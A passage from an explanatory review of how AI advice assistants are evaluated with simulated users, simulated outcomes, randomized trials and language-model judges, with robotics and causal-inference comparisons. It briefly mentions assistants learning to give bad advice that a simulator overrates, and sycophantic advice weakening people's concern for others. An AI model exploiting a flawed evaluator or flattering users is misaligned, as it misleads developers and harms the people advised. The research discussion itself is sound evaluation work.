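| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

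The agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator also predicted their results less accurately. The difference in success between the two American groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 19 points, although only 22 older speakers of African American Vernacular English took part. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

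A developer who tested only on simulated customers would not have seen that the agent served some people worse. Similarly, an assistant that gives advice could give less accurate answers about leases to tenants who write in one dialect. If the simulated tenants all write in another, the assistant's average score would not show this.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was at fault. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and the customer in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. People misunderstood their instructions or carried out only part of them, while simulated customers followed them more precisely. A developer relying on the simulator would therefore conclude that the agent needs to use its tools better, when the more common problem with people is that the agent can't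 cope with confusion.

Success rates also depended on the simulator. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Ranking assistants with simulated users

*SimulatorArena* reports more favourable results. It collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. In about half, the assistant tutored the person through a maths problem, and in the rest it helped them write a document, such as an email or a story. People rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers then had simulated users work on the same tasks with the same assistants, and GPT-4o rated those conversations.

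They grouped the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 averages for each task. They then calculated the rank correlation between the simulated and human averages.

| Task | Simulated user without a profile | With the best profile | GPT-4o rating the human conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Writing a document | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

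The last column shows how well GPT-4o's ratings matched people's when it read the real conversations. In tutoring, the correlation fell only from 0.83 to 0.77 when it read simulated conversations instead. A simulated tutoring conversation cost about $0.09, and a human one cost $5.33.

The profiles help explain the strong result, because GPT-4o wrote each one from the real conversation that the simulator was about to imitate. Depending on the version, a profile might describe how long the person's messages were, how they asked for clarification, which mathematical ideas they found hard, or what tone they wanted in their document. Nobody would have such a profile for a new user. The developer could describe the tenant's manner after she has talked to one assistant, but would then have to assume she would behave the same way with another.

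The 27 averages also pool different assistants and tasks, as Silwal and colleagues' robot study pooled different networks and tasks, so hard maths problems may account for some of the agreement. In document writing, people rated two small Phi-3 models below the other assistants, which they rated about equally. Much of the correlation for this task could therefore come from identifying those two models.

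The simulator's ratings also did little to distinguish good assistants from one another. When the researchers used the simulator to test 18 assistants on document writing, 17 received average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, and the other, Phi-3 Medium, received 5.57. A developer could use these ratings to reject a poor assistant, but not to choose between two good ones.

Two people who worked on the same document topic with the same assistant gave different ratings 78.5% of the time. In tutoring, only one person reached the right answer in 35.3% of such pairs. A simulator can therefore predict averages over many users well without being able to predict much about one tenant.

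### How these results fit together

The τ-bench studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users are poor substitutes for people, while *SimulatorArena* found that they rank assistants fairly well. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Both τ-bench studies had people talk to only one agent, so they measured something close to the roboticists' performance gap. *SimulatorArena* had people talk to nine assistants, so it could measure a correlation, which would stay the same if simulated users raised every assistant's score equally.

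Neither τ-bench study can show whether overly cooperative simulated customers raise every agent's success rate equally. Customers who explain everything help an agent that struggles with vague requests much more than one that handles them well, so testing with them would favour the weaker agent and could change the ranking. To check whether it does, researchers would have to repeat the human conversations with several agents.

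The simulated users also differed in the information they had. In *SimulatorArena*, the best ones had a description of the particular person they replaced. On τ-bench, they had the task instructions, and asking GPT-5-mini in general terms to behave more like a customer made it less realistic. But Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated customers to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups the simulations had represented worst. Instructions can evidently help when they match the people being simulated, but a developer needs data on those people to know whether the instructions match.

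All three studies measured conversations, ratings and the completion of tasks within a session. The closest things to consequences were a database entry, a maths answer and a finished document, which all existed by the end of the conversation. The customers on τ-bench had no real air purifier to return, and nobody checked whether the maths students could solve a similar problem a month later. A high score in any of these studies would support using a simulator to predict how the tenant's conversation will go, but not whether she will be glad she moved.

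None of the studies reports an SRCC or a similar figure for the simulated consequences of advice, and no other published study appears to. To calculate one, researchers would need to have several assistants advise comparable groups of real people, record how those people fared, and compare the results with an outcome simulator's score for each assistant.

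## What is lost without physical ground truth

Nobody has published an SRCC for the simulated consequences of advice, and cost is only part of the reason. A trial on a real robot produces ground truth, a record of what happened that doesn't depend on the simulator or on whoever describes the event. For the tenant, some of that record would be slow to collect, and some of it cannot exist.

### What a test on a real robot provides

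In Kadian and colleagues' navigation tests, whether the robot had stopped within 20 cm of its goal could be measured regardless of what the simulator had predicted. Parts of the tenant's year can be checked just as independently, since a bank statement shows the exit fee and payslips show how long the job lasted. But only she can report whether the move was worth it, and the assistant may have influenced her answer. If it told her that every good move starts with a few lonely months, she may count her loneliness as progress.

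Engineers can also repeat a test by putting the robot back at the start. They can run the same policy again to see how much of the result was luck, or run a different policy to compare the two. The tenant's year can't be repeated, so if it goes badly, nobody can tell from her case alone whether the advice was bad or she was unlucky.

Robot experiments also produce results sooner. Kadian and colleagues finished all their real runs in about 40 hours. The tenant's result takes a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the assistant, and people may respond differently to the new one.

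Success is also easier to define for a robot than for advice. Experts often disagree even about whether advice is harmful. While preparing a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to grade about 6,700 examples of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful), using written rubrics. Agreement between graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect), ranged from only 0.11 to 0.35 across subjects.

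The researchers then dropped the grades of the experts who agreed least with the others and removed examples still in dispute. A small model trained on the remaining 6,274 examples separated safe from harmful advice with 96% accuracy when the middle grade was excluded. Its accuracy across all five grades was 70%. A developer who saw only the 96% figure would not learn how often the experts had disagreed.

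Finally, the laws of physics limit how wrong a robot simulator can be. Even without measuring the floor, an engineer who assumes a friction coefficient between 0.1 and 1 can predict that a block launched at 2 m/s will slide 0.2 to 2 m before stopping. For the tenant, the terms of the lease set similar limits on the exit fee, but no comparable law limits how wrong a forecast of her friendships or her employer's plans can be.

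Physical laws help only if the simulator obeys them. The Habitat simulator let robots slide along walls, and learned video simulators sometimes make objects appear from nowhere. But an engineer who watches such a video can see that something is wrong. Errors are harder to see when a language model simulates a year of someone's life, because a year in which a tenant's employer withdraws its offer and a year in which it doesn't both look possible.

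### Only one outcome per person

Comparing two courses of action for one person raises a problem that no amount of patience can solve. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes it with a model that he credits to the statistician Donald Rubin. Let u be a person or object, t and c two things that could happen to it, and Y the result that matters. The effect of t compared with c is:

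effect on u = Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

For the tenant, t is moving and c is staying. If she moves, Y_t(u) is how her year turns out, and Y_c(u), the counterfactual outcome, is how it would have turned out had she stayed. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

The same problem applies to robots, but engineers have a good way around it. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on will usually claim to know that it would otherwise have stayed off, because it was off a moment ago. This assumes that the result doesn't depend on when the test takes place and that an earlier test doesn't affect a later one. The claim would be much weaker if the light had been flickering by itself. Holland notes that these assumptions often hold for physical devices. An engineer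 can run one controller, return the robot to its starting position and run another, but the tenant cannot return to 1 March with her old lease and no memory of the other city.

This leads to an argument against using the roboticists' methods on a single case:

1. Roboticists correct a simulator by comparing its predictions with real outcomes.
2. To correct a simulator's comparison of moving and staying for one tenant, a developer would need her outcome under both.
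3. She can do only one of them, so nobody observes the other outcome.
4. Even for the course she takes, only her own report shows how much the outcome was worth to her.
5. The developer therefore cannot correct the comparison from her case alone.

The first step is true of system identification, SRCC and methods that adjust a simulated average with a few real trials. Domain randomization is a partial exception, since a designer can vary a simulator without data but must then guess the range. The third step is certain, but the fourth is only partly true, because some of what matters to the tenant is money. The conclusion covers only her case and leaves open what a developer could learn from many tenants.

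Following many tenants is not enough by itself, however. Suppose a developer follows 1,000 tenants who considered moving, of whom half moved and half stayed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the movers' outcomes average 0.60 and the stayers' 0.50. Two simulators make these predictions for the same people:

| | Movers, if they move | Movers, if they stay | Stayers, if they stay | Stayers, if they move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
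| Follow-up records | 0.60 | Unknown | 0.50 | Unknown |
| Simulator P | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Simulator Q | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Both simulators match the records perfectly. In P, moving improves the average outcome by 0.10 in both groups. In Q, moving lowers the average by 0.05 in both groups, and the movers did better only because they would have done well anywhere, perhaps because they had more savings. An assistant trained with P would learn to recommend moving, and one trained with Q would learn to recommend staying. Following a million tenants in the same way would not help the developer choose between the simulators.

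Holland calls the recorded difference of 0.10 the "prima facie" effect. It is guaranteed to equal the true average effect only if the choice to move is unrelated to how people would fare if they moved or stayed. Tenants have reasons for moving or staying, so the choice is probably related to how they would fare.

### Confirming a model without verifying it

Earth scientists met a similar problem with models of groundwater and nuclear waste sites, which must also predict events that nobody can wait for or repeat. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify such a model, meaning show that it is true. Verification is possible only in a closed system, where every component is known to be correct, as in a mathematical proof. A model of a real site is open because it depends on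 measurements and assumptions that are always incomplete.

A simulator can make a correct prediction for the wrong reasons, because different models can produce the same output and two errors in one model can cancel out. Suppose a simulator predicts that ending the lease will cost the tenant three months' rent, made up of a two-month exit fee and one month with the flat empty. If the fee is actually one month's rent and the flat stays empty for two months, the total is right by accident. The same simulator will overestimate the cost for a tenant whose landlord already has someone waiting to move in, because it will still predict a two-month fee.

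Oreskes and colleagues say that observations can still confirm a model, meaning support it to some degree, and that the support grows as successful predictions become more numerous and varied. They also cite a review of five studies that checked earlier groundwater models against what happened later. None of the models had predicted accurately. Such models often reproduce past data well and then fail because they misrepresent the system or because conditions change. In several of the reviewed cases, the data covered too short a period to show the range of natural conditions. A tenancy simulator fitted to two years of rising rents could fail in the same way when rents fall.

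Other modellers are more optimistic. Rykiel (1996) reports that some writers on ecological models say modellers can validate a model, others that they can only invalidate one, and others that validation is impossible. Even if records can only count against a model, they are still very useful. If a simulator gives employers a 1% chance of withdrawing an offer and real employers withdraw 20 of 200, a developer knows the simulator is wrong without seeing anyone's counterfactual outcome.

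Robots also work in open systems, since they have to cope with wear, turbulence and unpredictable people, and this is a good objection to drawing a sharp line between the two fields. No two trials are exactly alike, and success with one policy doesn't guarantee success with the next, as AutoEval's tests of SIMPLER showed. Physical testing gave engineers an easy way to confirm a robot simulator repeatedly and to find out within hours when it was wrong, but for these reasons it never verified one.

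The objection is strongest for a robot that helps people over a long period. If a care robot encourages an elderly man to walk every day, it is about as hard to tell how much the robot affected his health a year later as it is to tell how much the assistant affected the tenant's year. For a robot that drives around a room, wear between runs is usually too small to affect the comparison.

### Averages from randomized trials

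A developer doesn't need the tenant's counterfactual outcome to judge an assistant. The value of a policy, J(π), is an average over many people, and Holland shows how to compare averages. If chance decides who gets t and who gets c, the two groups differ only by luck, so:

average effect = average Y among those who got t − average Y among those who got c

Deciding by coin toss who moved would settle the dispute between simulators P and Q. The average difference would be about +0.10 if P were right and −0.05 if Q were right. Developers are better placed than most to run such trials because they can randomly assign different assistants to different users. With outcomes for several assistants, they could calculate an SRCC, so the argument about a single tenant rules out much less than it may seem to.

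*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) randomized major decisions by having people who were struggling with a decision toss a coin to help them choose. For important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, people whose toss favored a change were more likely to make one. Six months later, they were also happier and more satisfied with their decisions than those whose toss favored keeping things as they were. Levitt takes this as a sign that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

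Random assignment to an assistant could replace the coin flip. Suppose tenants are randomly assigned to one of two assistants, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second decide to move. The first group's outcomes are 0.02 better on average. If the assistants affected outcomes only through that decision, the average benefit of moving would be 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.10 for the tenants whose decision depended on the assistant. That assumption may well fail, because one assistant might also tell people to photograph the flat before leaving.

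Such trials would need many people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is:

n ≈ 16 · σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and δ is the difference to detect, with an 80% chance of detecting it. If σ is 0.35 and δ is 0.02, each group needs about 4,900 tenants, whom the developer would have to follow for a year. A large developer could recruit that many, but not for every change to the assistant. Liang and colleagues turned to simulation partly because exposing real people to real consequences is practically and ethically difficult, and a trial has the same difficulties. A trial is easier to defend when people are undecided, as Levitt's participants were, than when one assistant gives advice that its developer believes is bad.

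An average can also hide what an adviser most needs to know. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 60% of tenants do well if they move and 50% do well if they stay. Two more simulators both agree with it:

| Share of tenants who would do well | Simulator R | Simulator S |
|---|---|---|
| Either way | 50% | 10% |
| Only if they move | 10% | 50% |
| Only if they stay | 0% | 40% |
| Neither way | 40% | 0% |
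| **Total if all move** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Total if all stay** | **50%** | **50%** |

If R is right, moving harms nobody, and even a perfect adviser could bring only 60% of tenants to a good outcome. If S is right, moving is a mistake for 40% of tenants, and an adviser who could identify those tenants would bring everyone to a good outcome. A larger trial would produce the same two totals.

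Holland warns that when effects vary a lot from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". His partial remedy is to estimate the effect separately for different groups. If tenants with savings gain from moving and tenants without savings lose, simulator R is wrong. Estimating by group works only for differences that somebody recorded.

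### A trial of personal advice

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues gives some idea of what such data look like. In July 2025, they recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Each person chose to focus on health, careers or relationships, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups. Eight groups got advice on a personal issue. The instructions to the model varied in whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included personal information about the participant. The control group talked about hobbies.

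Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and related subjects into a well-being score and measured its change from before the conversation. The table gives the differences between groups with 95% credible intervals.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
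| Followed the advice: personal issues minus hobbies | 16 points | 10 to 22 |
| Followed the advice: with personal information minus without | 4 points | 0.2 to 8 |
| Well-being straight after: personal issues minus hobbies | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Well-being at follow-up: personal issues minus hobbies | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Well-being at follow-up: with personal information minus without | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |

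Among people advised on personal issues, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. More than 60% said they had followed it even when a language model had classified it as high-stakes. Yet two to three weeks later, the well-being of the personal-issues group was about the same as that of the hobby group.

A developer could use these results to correct a simulator. A simulator in which only a third of people follow advice would disagree badly with the trial, and one whose stories show people much happier within weeks of getting advice would be wrong on average. The nine groups could also serve as nine policies for an SRCC. But the differences in well-being were so small that chance would largely determine how the groups ranked, and a low correlation would therefore be weak evidence against the simulator.

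The trial is much less useful for judging whether a particular piece of advice was right, because it did not randomize whether people followed the advice. Those who did gained 0.11 more in well-being at follow-up than those who did not, but the gap was 0.17 in the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Participants may also have reported following the advice because they thought the researchers expected it.

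The researchers also rightly protected participants by replacing any message that their harm detector flagged. They estimate that otherwise 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The trial therefore has almost no data on what happens after bad advice. This is a serious gap for correcting a simulator, because an assistant trained with a simulator tends to learn to give whatever bad advice the simulator overrates.

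Two to three weeks is also too short for the tenant, who would still be in her notice period. A general score for mood and health might not change much when she gets her deposit back.

What people say about advice can differ from its measured effect on their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. A developer who fitted a user simulator to the ratings would probably overestimate how much chatbots change donations.

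Even the longer studies last well under a year. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to personalized or ordinary chatbots, which gave them relationship advice on five consecutive days. Changes over time came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization. The researchers asked participants about regret over telling the chatbot personal information, but not over what they had done about their relationships.

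### Asking another model whether an outcome is plausible

When real outcomes are missing, a developer can ask a second language model whether a simulated year is plausible. This check is useful because it may catch errors, such as a tenant spending her deposit twice or an exit fee that contradicts the lease. A simulator that passes is valid in the narrow sense that Oreskes and colleagues allow, meaning that it is consistent and has no detectable flaws. They compare a numerical model to a novel, which may "ring true" although its events never happened.

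Selecting for plausibility can even make a simulator worse. In the earlier example about the job offer, waiting for a signed contract is better if the chance of withdrawal is above one in six. Suppose the real chance is 20% and the simulator gets it right. The judge accepts every year in which the offer holds, but rejects half of those in which the employer withdraws it, because they seem unlikely. Among the remaining years, the employer withdraws in:

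0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 11%

Each rejected year was less likely than a typical one, but removing them turned good advice into bad, because giving notice today now scores higher than waiting.

As with simulators, adding judges helps less when they share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including some from different companies.

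*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about how one sentence relates to another. The panel was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. A developer shouldn't take the simulator and its judge from the same company, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or underlying architecture.

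These studies could measure shared errors because they had human labels or known answers to compare with the judges' verdicts. For the tenant's year, a developer would see only that ten judges agreed, and could not tell whether that amounted to ten independent votes or two. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing a voting method on trusted examples before using it on new data, but someone would first have to collect those examples for outcomes like the tenant's.

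Even perfectly independent judges would not provide a measurement. A thermometer measures temperature because its reading changes when the temperature does. If the tenant's employer withdraws its offer, her bank balance and emails will change, but the judges' verdicts on the simulated year will not. Their agreement is evidence about what language models predict, and it can be good evidence about the world only if someone has already compared such predictions with real outcomes.

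### Six kinds of advice

Much of the advice people ask for has results that somebody can check, so the tenant's case doesn't represent all of it. The table at the end of this section grades six kinds of advice on four of the advantages of a physical test. The grades are rough judgements about typical cases.

Advice on fixing code comes closest to a robot trial, and is in some ways better, because a programmer can restore the old version exactly, try another fix, run the same tests and see both outcomes. The main weakness is that a program can pass its tests and still have faults. Advice on requesting a refund can be judged by whether the money arrives. A customer may have only one chance to ask, but many customers make similar requests, so a developer can randomly assign different wordings and compare the results.

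A buyer can easily check a television's features on delivery, but it is harder to tell how much the purchase was worth. The shop experiments avoid this problem because the experimenters wrote the formula for utility themselves.

Medicine has well-developed randomized trials but still faces Holland's problem with each patient. *Problem of causal inference*, a textbook section, describes a patient, Joyce, who lives four more years after the standard treatment. New surgery would have left her only one, but nobody will know that. Some medicines allow a closer comparison. A person with stable hay fever can take a tablet in some weeks and not in others, which roughly meets Holland's two conditions for repeating a test on the same subject.

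A family quarrel is the hardest case, because the advice affects people other than the person who asks for it. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to act for others' benefit in conflicts. If the assistant encourages a man to stop speaking to his sister, he may report that the advice was excellent even if she disagrees.

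| Advice | Is the outcome observed? | Is it early? | Is it repeatable? | Is success agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting a refund | Yes, the payment | Days or weeks | Across similar customers | Mostly |
| Fixing code | Yes, by running it | Seconds or minutes | Yes, almost exactly | Mostly, if the tests are good |
| Buying a television | Yes, for its features | On delivery | Partly, if the shop takes returns | On features, less on value |
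| Taking a medicine | Partly, through symptoms and tests | Hours to years | Sometimes, for stable conditions | Mostly, less on side effects |
| Ending the lease | Partly, for money and the job | About a year | No | On costs, not on whether it was worth it |
| Handling a family quarrel | Mainly through each person's account | Days to years | No | Often not |
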